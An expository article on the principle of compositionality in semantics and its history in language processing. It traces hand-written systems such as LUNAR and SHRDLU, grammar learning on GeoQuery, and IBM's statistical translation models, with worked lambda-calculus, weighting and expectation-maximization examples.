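# Symbolic, statistical and neural language processing, and the unsettled question of compositional meaning

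## What compositional meaning is, and two ways to build a language system

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that builds programs to work with human language, for example by translating it or answering questions about it. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. For roughly three decades after that, most researchers wrote the grammar and dictionary of such programs by hand, as rules. From the late 1980s they turned to programs that extract patterns from large collections of text. Today's strongest systems, the large language models, get nearly all their knowledge of language that way.

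This success did not settle an older argument about meaning. People understand sentences they have never met, apparently because they know the words and how words combine. Critics of neural networks, the kind of learned program used in language models, argue that these networks do not build up meanings in this way, or do so only inconsistently. Linguists and philosophers call the disputed property compositionality. It has an exact definition, but the definition alone rules out very little.

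### The principle, and one sentence worked through

According to the principle of compositionality, the meanings of an expression's parts and the way the parts combine determine the meaning of the whole. Most contemporary work in semantics, the study of meaning, presupposes this principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) notes. In *The Case for Compositionality*, the philosopher Zoltán Szabó (2008) adds that the principle has a tacit "that's all" clause, meaning that nothing else may contribute.

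One standard way to state the meaning of a sentence is to state the conditions under which it is true. The meanings of the three words in "every dog barks" should therefore combine into such a condition. The usual way to combine them is function application, which treats the meaning of one part as a function and the meaning of its neighbor as the input. The output is the meaning of the two together.

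Semanticists write these functions with the Greek letter lambda. The expression λx. x + 2 names the function that takes a number x and returns x + 2. To apply it to 3, drop the "λx." and put 3 wherever x stood, which gives 3 + 2. The same notation works for words:

- dog: λx. dog(x), a function that takes an individual and returns "true" if that individual is a dog and "false" otherwise
- barks: λx. barks(x), which does the same for barking
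- every: λP. λQ. ∀x [P(x) → Q(x)], where ∀x means "for every individual x" and the arrow means "if … then"

"Every" differs from its neighbors in that its inputs are themselves functions. It takes one property, P, then another, Q, and returns "true" if everything with the first property also has the second. Coppock and Champollion (2025), in *Invitation to Formal Semantics*, derive "every singer smiled" from an entry of this form, and "every dog barks" goes the same way. In the grammar of the sentence "every" combines with "dog" first, so the meaning of "dog" replaces P:

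every dog: λQ. ∀x [dog(x) → Q(x)]

This is a function still missing one property. The phrase "every dog" then combines with "barks", whose meaning replaces Q:

every dog barks: ∀x [dog(x) → barks(x)]

The formula means that for every individual, if it is a dog, it barks. Suppose the world contains two dogs, Rex and Fido, and a cat, Tom. If both dogs bark, the formula is true whatever Tom does, since the condition concerns only dogs. If Fido is silent, the formula is false. Nobody had to list the meaning of the whole sentence in advance. If we replace "every" with "no", which Coppock and Champollion write as λP. λQ. ¬∃x [P(x) ∧ Q(x)] ("there is no x with both properties"), the same two steps give the meaning of "no dog barks".

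The meaning of a sentence depends on its structure as well as its words. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words but describe different events. Let d be the dog and m the man, and let "bites" mean λy. λx. bites(x, y), a function that takes the one bitten and then the biter. A verb combines with its object before its subject, so in "dog bites man" the function takes m and then d, which gives bites(d, m). In "man bites dog" it takes d and then m, which gives bites(m, d).

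The logician Richard Montague, whose papers of around 1970 shaped modern formal semantics, gave the principle a general mathematical form. Let m be the assignment of meanings to expressions. Then for every grammatical rule F that joins expressions a and b there must be an operation G on meanings such that

m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)).

In the example F joins "every dog" to "barks", and G is function application.

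### Productivity and systematicity

Two observations about speakers supply the main evidence for the principle. The first is productivity, the ability to understand and produce an unlimited number of new and longer expressions from known parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a sentence about a book thief who steals short books before long ones because short books fit better in large coats. Readers understand this sentence without having seen it before, whereas a reader who has never seen the word "lugubrious" needs it explained.

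Systematicity means that people who understand some expressions also understand others that recombine their parts. Someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally understand "the dog is awake". It is less clear how far this pattern extends. People who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" probably don't all understand "within a watch", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that anyone who calls a language systematic already assumes that all its expressions sort naturally into non-overlapping categories.

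Productivity and systematicity are abilities of a speaker or a machine, while compositionality is a feature of the relation between expressions and their meanings. Semanticists propose compositionality as the best explanation of the two abilities, but there can be other explanations. For example, chess players write "Nb5" for a knight's move to the square b5, and anyone who knows the notation can follow the record of a game they have never seen. If the meaning of "Nb5" is a particular move, the symbols alone do not determine it, because which knight moved, and from where, depends on the earlier moves. On this view of its meanings, chess notation is not compositional, yet its readers are productive and systematic. A defender of compositionality can save the principle by changing what counts as the meaning, so that "Nb5" means only that some knight moves from somewhere to b5 and the reader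 infers the rest.

Language models process and produce new sentences fluently. If they do so without composing meanings, then productivity and systematicity are weaker evidence that people compose meanings. How these models work therefore matters to linguists as well as engineers.

### Why the principle alone is weak

The freedom to adjust meanings goes much further than the chess example suggests. In 1994 the IBM researcher Wlodek Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that any assignment of meanings whatever, however erratic, has a compositional counterpart. Given an assignment m, there is another assignment μ such that for any expressions s and t

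μ(s·t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

The left-hand equation derives the new meaning of a combination from its parts by function application, and the right-hand equation lets us recover the old meanings from the new ones.

Zadrozny's construction turns each meaning into a lookup table. In the idiom "high seas", which means the open sea, "high" has nothing to do with height. The construction gives "high" a new meaning, a list that pairs "wall" with the meaning of "high wall" and "seas" with the open sea. The idiom then satisfies the definition, because mathematics allows a function to be defined case by case.

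Compositionality becomes a substantive claim again once the functions that combine meanings are restricted. Zadrozny's example is the value of a written number. If a grammar builds numerals by adding digits on the right, a simple rule multiplies the old value by ten and adds the new digit, so 30 followed by 5 gives 305. If the grammar adds digits on the left, the new digit counts for tens, hundreds or thousands depending on how many digits follow, and Zadrozny proved that no polynomial in the two values gives the right result. For example, "5" and "05" both stand for five, but putting a 3 in front gives 35 in the first case and 305 in the second.

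According to the logician Dag Westerståhl's *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality* (1998), a counterexample to compositionality is a pair of expressions that have the same meaning but yield different meanings when the same rule applies to them. Belief reports are the classic case in English. "Biblioklept" and "book thief" are synonyms, yet Carla may believe that book thieves steal without believing that biblioklepts do, perhaps because she does not know the rarer word.

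Westerståhl objects that Zadrozny's theorem makes such cases disappear without explaining them. Pairing every expression with its old meaning, and using the pair as its new meaning, would do the same more simply. No two expressions would then share a meaning, so no counterexample could arise, but this would explain nothing about language. In *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* (2000), Lappin and Zadrozny replied that the critics were adding a demand the definition does not contain. If two supposed synonyms behave differently in some larger phrase, any compositional assignment has to give them different values. They also proved that a version of the encoding gives identical values to expressions that are interchangeable everywhere.

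The reply seems correct if we take the definition literally, but it also means that the definition alone excludes nothing. A claim about compositionality has content only once someone specifies what the parts are, what they mean, and which ways of combining them are allowed. This applies to machines as well as grammars. A program that stored every phrase in a giant table could satisfy the definition, so researchers who test a program for compositionality must decide in advance which meanings are correct and which new combinations a competent learner should handle, and their conclusions depend on those decisions.

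### Two questions under one label

Language systems differ in where their knowledge comes from and how they represent meaning. People can write the knowledge by hand, or a program can learn it from data. Meaning can be represented as discrete units in explicit structures, like the formula ∀x [dog(x) → barks(x)], or as vectors, which are lists of numbers. These two choices are independent, but histories of the field often conflate them by contrasting "symbolic" systems with "statistical" ones.

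Language systems can be written by hand or learned from data, and they can use discrete symbols or vectors. All four combinations exist. LUNAR, a program of the early 1970s that answered geologists' questions about moon rocks, used hand-written rules and discrete structures. IBM's translation system of around 1990 learned probabilities from data, but it still assigned them to discrete words. Neural networks learn from data and represent words and sentences as vectors. Hand-designed vector systems are rarer. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky designed one such method, the tensor product representation, which stores symbolic structures in vectors.

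When a neural network fails a test of compositionality, the cause may be its vectors, its learning procedure or its data, and the failure alone does not show which. The division between the camps has also changed. In *Compositionality or generalization?*, the linguist Christopher Potts (2019) quoted a 2012 remark that computational semantics divides into two views, one modeling word meaning by patterns of use and the other by formal logic, and commented, "Not anymore!"

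### Networks, training sets and test sets

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations. In *Semantics and Deep Learning*, Abzianidze, Bylinina and Paperno give the example of GloVe, a collection of word vectors that represents every English word as a list of fifty numbers. The list for "government" begins 0.388, −1.083, 0.450. A layer of the network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as turning negative results into zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. A language model's last layer produces a probability for each possible next word. After "The cat is sitting", the model in their example assigns 34 percent to a full stop, 23 percent to "on" and 8 percent to "under".

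Training sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It starts with arbitrary weights, compares the network's output for an example with the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples, called the training set. Since the network might have memorized these examples, researchers measure its performance on a test set of examples kept out of training. The division of a dataset into training and test sets is called a split.

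The usual random split between training and test data proves little about compositionality, because a test sentence drawn from thousands of similar ones will have close relatives in the training set, and a network can do well by interpolating between them. A better test withholds a whole kind of combination from training. In the best-known case, the training set contains the command "jump" only on its own, along with other verbs followed by "twice", and the test set contains "jump twice". This tests lexical generalization, which means using a known word in a familiar structure where it never appeared in training. Structural generalization means interpreting a structure that never appeared in training, such as a deeper nesting of clauses.

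Even a perfect score on such a split is evidence only about a network's behavior. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes outcome compositionality, in which only the behavior looks compositional, from process compositionality, in which the steps of the computation themselves correspond to a compositional analysis. Evidence of process compositionality requires examining the vectors inside the network.

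### Nine cases, from the 1970s to 2026

- Early 1970s and 1996: William Woods and colleagues built LUNAR from hand-written rules; a generation later, researchers trained programs to turn the questions of GeoQuery, a collection about US geography, into database queries.
- 1988 to 1993: IBM researchers built a translation system on probabilities estimated from pairs of translated sentences.
- 1988 onward: Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot explain systematicity, and Smolensky replied.
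- About 2008 to 2013: Researchers tried to compute the vectors of phrases from the vectors of words.
- 2018: Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, the source of the "jump" test.
- 2020 to 2023: Researchers released CFQ, COGS and SLOG, which pair sentences with database queries or logical forms, formulas that state what a sentence means.
- 2023: Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small artificial tasks so that it would learn to recombine words.
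- The 2020s: Researchers tested large language models on the meaning of new sentences.
- Up to 2026: With a method called DISCOVER, researchers looked for symbolic structure in the vectors of trained networks.

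## LUNAR and GeoQuery: turning questions into database queries

Databases were convenient for early research on meaning because their subject matter is limited and a wrong interpretation of a question usually produces a wrong answer. In semantic parsing, a program turns a sentence into a logical form or a database query. LUNAR did this in the early 1970s with hand-written rules. Three decades later, Zettlemoyer and Collins (2005), in *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*, trained a program to do it for questions about US geography. Both systems produced explicit formulas and differed mainly in where their rules came from.

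### One question through LUNAR

William Woods and colleagues at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman built LUNAR with support from NASA, which was accumulating chemical analyses of the rock and soil from the Apollo missions. Woods (1978) explained in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* that a geologist should be able to ask about aluminum in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the database listed aluminum as AL2O3 and the rocks as TYPEAS. The program had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 chemical analyses.

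One of Woods's examples is "What is the average modal plagioclase concentration for lunar samples that contain rubidium?" Plagioclase is a mineral, and "modal" signals that the geologist wants its share of the sample as a whole. A parser first works out the grammatical structure, which is roughly

[what is [the average of [modal plagioclase concentrations for [lunar samples that [contain rubidium]]]]]

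A second component turns this structure into a formula by means of rules, each with a pattern and an action. The pattern of the rule for "contain" requires a subject that is a sample, the verb "have" or "contain", and an object that is an element, oxide or isotope. Its action inserts the interpretations of subject and object into the frame (CONTAIN __ __). The formula for the whole question grows from the inside out:

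- "that contain rubidium": (CONTAIN X RB), where X stands for a sample still to be specified.
- "lunar samples that contain rubidium": the variable X, plus a frame that means "for samples X such that X contains rubidium, __".
- "modal plagioclase concentrations for" those samples: (DATALINE X OVERALL PLAG), the lines of the table that give the plagioclase content of sample X.
- "the average of": an instruction to pool the lines for all the samples in the frame and average them.
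- "what is": (PRINTOUT __), a command to print the result.

With some bookkeeping removed, the finished formula is

(FOR THE A / (AVERAGE C / (UNION X / (SEQ SAMPLES) : (CONTAIN X RB) ; (DATALINE X OVERALL PLAG))) ; (PRINTOUT A))

Here the slash introduces the set to search, the colon a condition on its members, and the semicolon the action to take on those that meet it. SEQ SAMPLES is the list of all samples. Each capitalized operator names a small program, so the computer can run the formula directly. CONTAIN, for instance, checks the database and returns true or false. Woods called this approach procedural semantics. He took the philosophers' idea that a sentence's meaning lies in its truth conditions and expressed those conditions as procedures.

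### Quantifiers, negation and nesting

The frame with a blank plays the same role as "every dog" did as a function still missing a property. In "every sample contains silicon", the noun phrase leaves X in the subject position and contributes (FOR EVERY X / SAMPLE ; __), and the clause (CONTAIN X SIO2) fills the blank. Because the frame can wrap around larger or smaller parts of a sentence, LUNAR could distinguish readings that a keyword search would treat as the same.

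"Every sample contains some element" normally means that each sample has some element or other. LUNAR's formula places the quantifier for elements inside the quantifier for samples. With the order reversed, the formula would mean that a single element occurs in all the samples. The program nested quantifiers in the order of the words unless something else determined their order. Its rules also produced different formulas for "What is the average concentration of silicon in breccias?", which asks for one number for all breccias (rocks made of cemented fragments), and the same question with "in each breccia", which asks for a separate average per rock.

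"Every sample does not contain silicon" can mean that no sample contains it or that some samples lack it. The formalism could generate both readings, but Woods gave the demonstration version only the rule for the first reading, because a user who wanted the second could type "Not every sample contains silicon".

The pieces also combined in ways nobody had planned, so LUNAR was productive within its small subject. The program needed a procedure that listed the minerals, and it could count whatever it could list, so it could answer "How many minerals are there?" without a special rule.

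LUNAR was not strictly compositional, however. Potts quotes the linguist David Dowty's demanding version of the principle, in which a rule that combines two phrases may use the meaning of each phrase only as a whole. Woods's rules could use the interpretations of a phrase's parts at any depth. They could also interpret the same phrase differently under "average" than elsewhere. Woods thought a tighter pairing of grammar rules with meaning rules was possible for English but less convenient, because the structure of English sentences does not match the structure of the formulas closely enough.

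### The 1971 demonstration

Woods's team showed a preliminary version of LUNAR at a lunar science conference in 1971. According to Tennant's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors* (1980), the program answered 78 percent of 111 requests correctly. Another 12 percent failed because of clerical mistakes, such as dictionary errors, that the team could easily correct. The remaining 10 percent failed because of serious problems in parsing or interpretation.

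The result is impressive because the geologists had no instructions about phrasing. But the team accepted only questions about what the database contained, and excluded comparatives, which the program could not yet handle. Tennant adds that a typist entered the questions, so the program was not tested on the geologists' own spelling, punctuation and abbreviations. The test therefore measured how much of the geologists' English the program covered, but showed little about whether it could answer what they wanted to know. According to Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*, the program had much more trouble with questions from people who were not geologists. Woods acknowledged that LUNAR was never tested in real operational use.

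### SHRDLU and the limits of hand-written rules

The other famous program of the period was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd described in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, an MIT report of February 1971. SHRDLU controlled a simulated robot arm above a table of colored blocks and pyramids. A user could tell it to move a block, ask what stood on what, and refer back to earlier remarks. The published conversation with SHRDLU contains a wide range of English constructions.

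According to Tennant, the computational linguist Stanley Petrick examined that range in 1976. Petrick recombined constructions from the published conversation into different sentences, adding no new words or concepts. Winograd went through the list and thought that the program could process few of them. Petrick relied on Winograd's judgment and did not run the program. Critics of neural networks would later use much the same test.

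Tennant gives the example of LADDER, a program for answering questions about ships, which accepted "What is the distance between PECOS and Honolulu" but rejected "What is the distance between Honolulu and PECOS". Explicit rules alone therefore do not make a system systematic. The program treats the two orders alike only if its programmers have written a rule general enough to cover both.

Developers often had reason to write narrower rules, since a restricted subject allows shortcuts. PLANES, a program for querying aircraft records that Tennant tested, treated "perform" as referring to maintenance, its most frequent use in that database. It therefore handled a question about how many maintenances "were performed" in a given week but failed on "How many flights did plane 3 perform in May".

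Woods identified similar weaknesses in LUNAR. In "Give me the average analysis of breccias for all major elements", the phrase "for all major elements" could grammatically modify "give", "analysis" or "breccias". People choose "analysis" because they know that one analyzes a rock for an element. LUNAR had no general way to judge which reading was most plausible, and Woods attributed much of its success to the small number of sensible things one can ask about moon rocks. LUNAR's treatment of "average over" also made it accept odd phrases such as "the concentration of silicon over S10046", where S10046 is a single sample. That did little harm when users asked short, sensible questions, but in longer sentences a parser has more chances to make mistakes by accepting such phrases.

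In a narrow field, developers could add a rule whenever a sentence failed, until failures became rare. Woods expected this to be much harder in less restricted fields. *Natural language interfaces to databases* (Copestake and Sparck Jones, 1990) found that practical use of such interfaces was still far from widespread two decades after LUNAR. Large grammars and dictionaries were hard to build, and wider coverage made ambiguity worse, because each added word sense or construction can give old sentences unwanted readings. Copestake and Sparck Jones remarked that language interfaces were most successful in adventure games, where working out which commands the program accepts is part of the puzzle.

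The work also had to start again with each new database. *Transportable Natural-Language Interfaces To Databases*, a paper from the research institute SRI, noted that this took considerable effort from a computer professional specially trained in computational linguistics and databases. It proposed a program that would collect the necessary information by asking questions of someone who knew the database but not the technology. Machine learning researchers went further and tried to extract the rules from examples.

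### A grammar learned from GeoQuery

GeoQuery is a collection of 880 English questions about US geography, each paired with a formal query. John Zelle and Raymond Mooney used part of it in 1996 to train CHILL, a program that learned how to apply parsing steps but needed a ready-made dictionary of word meanings. Zettlemoyer and Collins wanted a program that learned the dictionary as well. Their paper won its conference's best paper award. In the Stanford lecture *From utterances to logical forms*, MacCartney (2014) credits it with starting the "modern era" of semantic parsing.

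Their program uses combinatory categorial grammar, in which the dictionary, or lexicon, holds nearly all the information about how words combine. Each entry gives a word, a grammatical category and a meaning:

- "Utah": category NP, meaning utah
- "Idaho": category NP, meaning idaho
- "borders": category (S\NP)/NP, meaning λx. λy. borders(y, x)

NP stands for a noun phrase and S for a sentence. A forward slash marks something missing on the right, and a backslash marks something missing on the left. "Borders" therefore needs a noun phrase on its right and then another on its left to make a sentence. Its meaning is a function that takes their meanings in the same order.

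In "Utah borders Idaho", the verb first combines with "Idaho". The category (S\NP)/NP loses its right-hand NP, and idaho replaces x:

"borders Idaho": category S\NP, meaning λy. borders(y, idaho)

This phrase then combines with "Utah" on its left, and utah replaces y:

"Utah borders Idaho": category S, meaning borders(utah, idaho)

The same three entries give borders(idaho, utah) for "Idaho borders Utah", so the reversal that defeated LADDER needs no further rule. The grammar also handles nesting. GeoQuery includes the question "What states border the state that borders the most states", whose logical form has three layers. With n and m as abbreviations, they are

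- n(y) = count(λz. state(z) ∧ borders(y, z)), the number of states that y borders
- m = arg max(λy. state(y), n), the state with the highest such number
- λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x, m), the states that border m

Putting the first two layers in place of n and m gives the complete formula.

### How the program learns entries and weights

The training data contains only sentences and logical forms, so it doesn't show that "borders" corresponds to the predicate borders, or how a sentence breaks into phrases. The program first runs a procedure named GENLEX, which uses ten templates to propose categories that could have contributed to the logical form. A constant such as utah suggests a noun phrase, and a predicate with two arguments suggests a transitive verb. GENLEX then pairs each proposed category with every string of words in the sentence. For "Utah borders Idaho", the results include the three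 correct entries and many wrong ones, such as "borders" as a name for Idaho.

To sort the good entries from the bad, the program gives each entry a number, its weight. The score of an analysis is the sum of the weights of the entries it uses, and the probability of an analysis is

P(analysis | sentence) = e^score / (sum of e^score over all analyses of the sentence)

The name "New York", which may mean the city or the state, shows how training changes the weights. If a sentence has two analyses that differ only in this entry, and the weights are 1.5 for the city and 0.5 for the state, the formula gives the city reading a probability of 73 percent and the state reading 27 percent. For each entry, the program compares the number of times it occurs in correct analyses with its expected number of occurrences over all analyses under the model. If the logical form in the training data refers to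 the state, these numbers are 1 and 0.27 for the state entry, so its weight rises in proportion to the difference, 0.73, and the city's weight falls by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1, the starting value in the experiments, the weights become about 0.57 for the state and 1.43 for the city, and the probability of the state reading rises from 27 to 30 percent. Repeated over all the training sentences, these steps favor entries that consistently contribute to correct formulas.

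The program alternates this adjustment with pruning. It parses each training sentence with all the candidates, keeps only the entries in the best-scoring correct analysis, and then estimates the weights again. On GeoQuery, GENLEX proposed an average of 393.8 entries per training sentence, and pruning left 5.1. The remaining entries with the highest weights included "run through", paired with a predicate for a river that crosses a state, and "the largest", paired with a function that picks the member of a set with the greatest area.

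Entries may also cover several words. Zettlemoyer and Collins give the example of "the Mississippi", which means the river, although "Mississippi" alone means the state. Storing the whole phrase is easier than deriving its meaning from "the" and "Mississippi". The learned grammar composes most meanings from their parts and can store exceptions like this one.

### What the grammar achieved

Zettlemoyer and Collins trained the program on 600 of the questions and tested it on the other 280. They counted an answer as correct only if the entire logical form was right. Precision, the share correct among the questions the program found an analysis for, was 96.25 percent. Recall, the share correct among all test questions, was 79.29 percent. By these figures the program got about 222 questions right and nine wrong, and found no analysis for about fifty. An earlier learned system, COCKTAIL, reached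 89.92 percent precision and 79.40 percent recall in a somewhat different test, but its developers had supplied an extensive dictionary that already linked words like "borders" to predicates.

The gap between precision and recall comes largely from the templates. During development the program failed to parse 9.3 percent of its own training sentences. It could not parse "Through which states does the Mississippi run", for example, because no template produces an entry that lets "run" combine with "through" at the front of the sentence. People had written the templates, so the old problem of coverage returned on a smaller scale.

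The test was also limited because its 280 questions came from the same collection as the training questions, and Zettlemoyer and Collins did not deliberately withhold any kind of structure from training. Their scores show that the grammar generalized to new questions of a familiar sort. Researchers later built harder splits for benchmarks such as CFQ, COGS and SLOG.

### Composition supplies the candidates, learning chooses

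In *Bringing machine learning and compositional semantics together*, Liang and Potts (2014) generalize from systems of this kind, arguing that the divide between logical and statistical semantics was rapidly eroding because models could now learn compositional theories of meaning from data.

Their illustration is a small grammar for arithmetic in words. It allows two compositional analyses of "two minus two times two." If "two minus two" forms a unit, the result is 0, and if "two times two" does, it is −2. The grammar determines only which meanings are possible, but a learner that scores analyses by weighted features, much as Zettlemoyer and Collins's program does, can pick up the preferred one from examples.

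How a learner generalizes also depends on how people represent its data. Liang and Potts imagine a program that must learn from seven examples whether a number written in words is odd or even, and "eighty" occurs only in the even ones. If the program uses all the words, it wrongly labels "eighty five" as even, but if it uses only the last word, it gets it right. A larger training set would also fix the error. The structure people build into a learner can thus make up for missing data, which is part of what a grammar contributes.

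GeoQuery is therefore evidence that a system can combine learning with compositional structure. It does not address the critics' argument about neural networks, because Zettlemoyer and Collins's program manipulates discrete symbols and only the numbers attached to them are continuous. Potts later became more reserved about the principle of compositionality itself, and said in 2019 that it is "too constraining" when a system learns its semantic representations. Woods's rules had already departed from the strict version of the principle for practical reasons, looking inside phrases whenever that was useful.

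### What people still had to supply

Learning replaced much of the rule-writing, but someone had to design the formal language, with predicates such as state, borders and size, and write a correct formula for each training question. Zettlemoyer and Collins converted the existing formulas to lambda notation by hand. They also wrote the ten templates and the entries for general words like "what", and took place names from the database.

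Liang and Potts discuss training data that takes less work to produce because people supply only the answer to each question, and the program must find a logical form that produces it. Answers are weaker evidence than logical forms, however. Given only that "two plus two" yields 4, a learner cannot tell whether "plus" means addition or multiplication, and it needs further examples such as "two plus three" to decide.

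Learning from either kind of data still requires a formal language, which is the main obstacle to handling open text. A few dozen predicates may be enough for questions about rivers and borders, but nobody had a set of predicates for everything that people write about. Translation offered a way around the problem because human translators had already produced large numbers of sentence pairs. Around 1990, researchers at IBM used these pairs to build a translation system with no representation of meaning.

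## IBM's statistical translation system and the field's turn to data

When IBM's researchers began working on translation, most linguists thought probabilities had little to contribute to the study of language. The best-known reason was a short argument Noam Chomsky had published in 1957.

### Chomsky's two strings and Pereira's reply

In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky compared two strings of words:

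- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

English speakers accept "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical, though it makes no sense, and reject "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless." Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English discourse. Any statistical model would then have to rule out both on the same grounds, so it could not explain why speakers accept only the first.

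In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira pointed out in *Formal grammar and information theory* that this argument depends on the unstated assumption that a probabilistic model gives zero probability to anything it has not seen. That is true of a model that uses observed frequencies as its probabilities. But statisticians had already published a better method in 1953, which sets aside some probability for unseen events. Such methods are known as smoothing.

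Pereira then tried the two strings on a simple model. The model multiplies together the probabilities of each word given the word before it, and it estimates those probabilities by way of sixteen classes of words:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(y | c)

Here x is the previous word, y the next word and c a class, and the sum runs over all sixteen classes. Training on newspaper text, without hand labeling, determines which words belong to each class and how strongly. Suppose "green" never comes before "ideas" in the training text but does come before many other nouns. It then probably leads to a class full of nouns, including "ideas". If "green" leads to that class with probability 0.5, and "ideas" has probability 0.001 within it, this class alone gives "green ideas" a probability of 0.0005. The classes also reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million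 possible word pairs, but the model needs only 320,000 numbers.

The model gave the grammatical string about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, later repeated the comparison with a cruder model, trained on books printed between 1800 and 1954 to keep Chomsky's famous sentence out of the data. The ratio was still about 10,000. Sprouse et al. report a ratio of only about 38 with trigrams, or sequences of three words. The size of the difference depends heavily on the model, but all three models give the grammatical string a higher probability.

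Pereira's result refutes the claim that every statistical model must treat the two strings alike, but it does not show that grammaticality is a kind of probability. A long grammatical sentence full of rare words can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Sprouse et al. accept that Chomsky's argument fails for this pair of strings, but they tested probabilistic models on the examples that linguists use and found that the models missed many clear-cut contrasts that existing grammars capture.

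Pereira's model does not answer Chomsky's second argument. English allows clauses inside clauses, so words that depend on each other can be any distance apart. In "The dog that chased the cats barks", the form "barks" depends on "dog", but a model of word pairs predicts it from "cats" alone. Pereira's model can also rank the two strings without any account of what their words mean.

### Translation as a noisy channel

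The statistical approach to translation came from speech recognition. Frederick Jelinek recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that IBM started a speech group in 1972 because it feared that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition promised to use a lot of it. Jelinek, who soon led the group, had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. The group treated a speaker's words as a message and the sound as a distorted version of it.

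Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, applied the same idea to French and English. To translate a French sentence f, imagine that it began as an English sentence e and that a noisy channel turned it into French. The task is to recover the most probable original. By Bayes' theorem,

P(e | f) = P(e) · P(f | e) / P(f)

The French sentence f is the same for every candidate English sentence e, so P(f) doesn't affect the choice. The program therefore looks for the e that maximizes P(e) · P(f | e). The first factor, the language model, measures how likely e is as an English sentence. The second, the translation model, measures how likely f is as a translation of e.

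This division of labor allows the translation model to be crude. Suppose it ignores word order and gives "la maison" the same probability, 0.2, as a translation of "the house" and of "house the". If the language model gives "the house" a probability a thousand times higher than "house the", the product is also a thousand times higher, and the program chooses the right order.

IBM's language models used short sequences of words. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the two before it. To see how much word order such a model could recover, Brown and colleagues split 38 English sentences of at most ten words into individual words, then used a trigram model to search for the most probable order of each set. It restored 24 sentences exactly and kept the meaning of another eight. In one of the six failures, it turned "In our organization research has two missions" into "In our missions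 research organization has two". Brown and colleagues had no doubt that longer sentences would have produced worse results.

These models regularly had to handle events that were absent from their training data. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports that the training text for Candide, the later version of IBM's system, contained about 75 million different trigrams, of which some 54 million occurred only once. Many valid trigrams must therefore have been missing altogether. Candide handled this by combining a trigram's frequency with the frequencies of its last two words and its last word, plus a small constant probability for any word in the vocabulary.

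### Learning word translations from sentence pairs

The data for the translation model came from the Canadian parliament, which by law publishes its proceedings in French and English. Brown and colleagues obtained about 100 million English words with the corresponding French text, and used a program that compared sentence lengths to extract about three million sentence pairs. Nobody had marked which French word translated which English word.

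They called such a set of links between words an alignment. One of their examples pairs "John does beat the dog" with "Le chien est battu par Jean" ("The dog is beaten by John"). "John" produces "Jean", "the" produces "Le", "dog" produces "chien", and "beat" produces both "est" and "battu". "Does" produces nothing, and "par" comes from an empty word that the model adds to every English sentence.

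The model has three sets of probabilities. Translation probabilities measure how likely an English word is to produce a given French word. Fertility probabilities measure how likely it is to produce a given number of French words. Distortion probabilities measure how likely those words are to go in a given position in the French sentence.

Given the alignments, the program could estimate these numbers by counting, and given the numbers, it could work out which alignments were likely. Since it has neither at the start, it uses expectation maximization, which begins with a guess and alternates between the two steps. In 1993 the IBM researchers published the mathematics of five translation models of increasing complexity. The simplest, Model 1, has only translation probabilities and ignores word order.

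Two sentence pairs are enough to show Model 1 at work, if we leave out the empty word:

- the house / la maison
- the flower / la fleur

Let t(la | the) be the probability that "the" produces "la". There are three French words, so every translation probability starts at 1/3.

In the first step of round one, the program divides each French word among the English words in its sentence pair, in proportion to their current probabilities. These are all equal, so each English word gets half. In the second step, the program adds up each English word's shares. "The" receives half of "la" from each pair, which makes 1, plus half of "maison" and half of "fleur". Its total is 2, so t(la | the) = 1/2 and t(maison | the) = t(fleur | the) = 1/4. "House" receives half of "la" and half of "maison", so both of its probabilities are 1/2.

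In round two "la" is again split equally, since "the" and "house" both give it a probability of 1/2. But "maison" now has a probability of 1/4 from "the" and 1/2 from "house", so "the" receives one third of its count and "house" two thirds. The same happens with "fleur". The total for "the" is 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 5/3, so t(la | the) = 1 ÷ 5/3 = 3/5. The total for "house" is 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6, so t(maison | house) rises to 4/7.

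| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t(la \| the) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 9/13 |
| t(maison \| house) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 16/25 |

Both numbers approach 1 as the rounds continue. Because "la" occurs with "the" in both pairs, the model gradually aligns those two words, which leaves "maison" for "house". Each round also improves the fit to the data. Given "the house", the probability of "la maison" among all two-word French strings rises from 0.111 to 0.188 and then to 0.198.

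For the more complex models, the procedure can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Model 1 does not have this problem, so the IBM researchers used its results as the starting point for Model 2, then used each model's results to start the next, up to Model 5.

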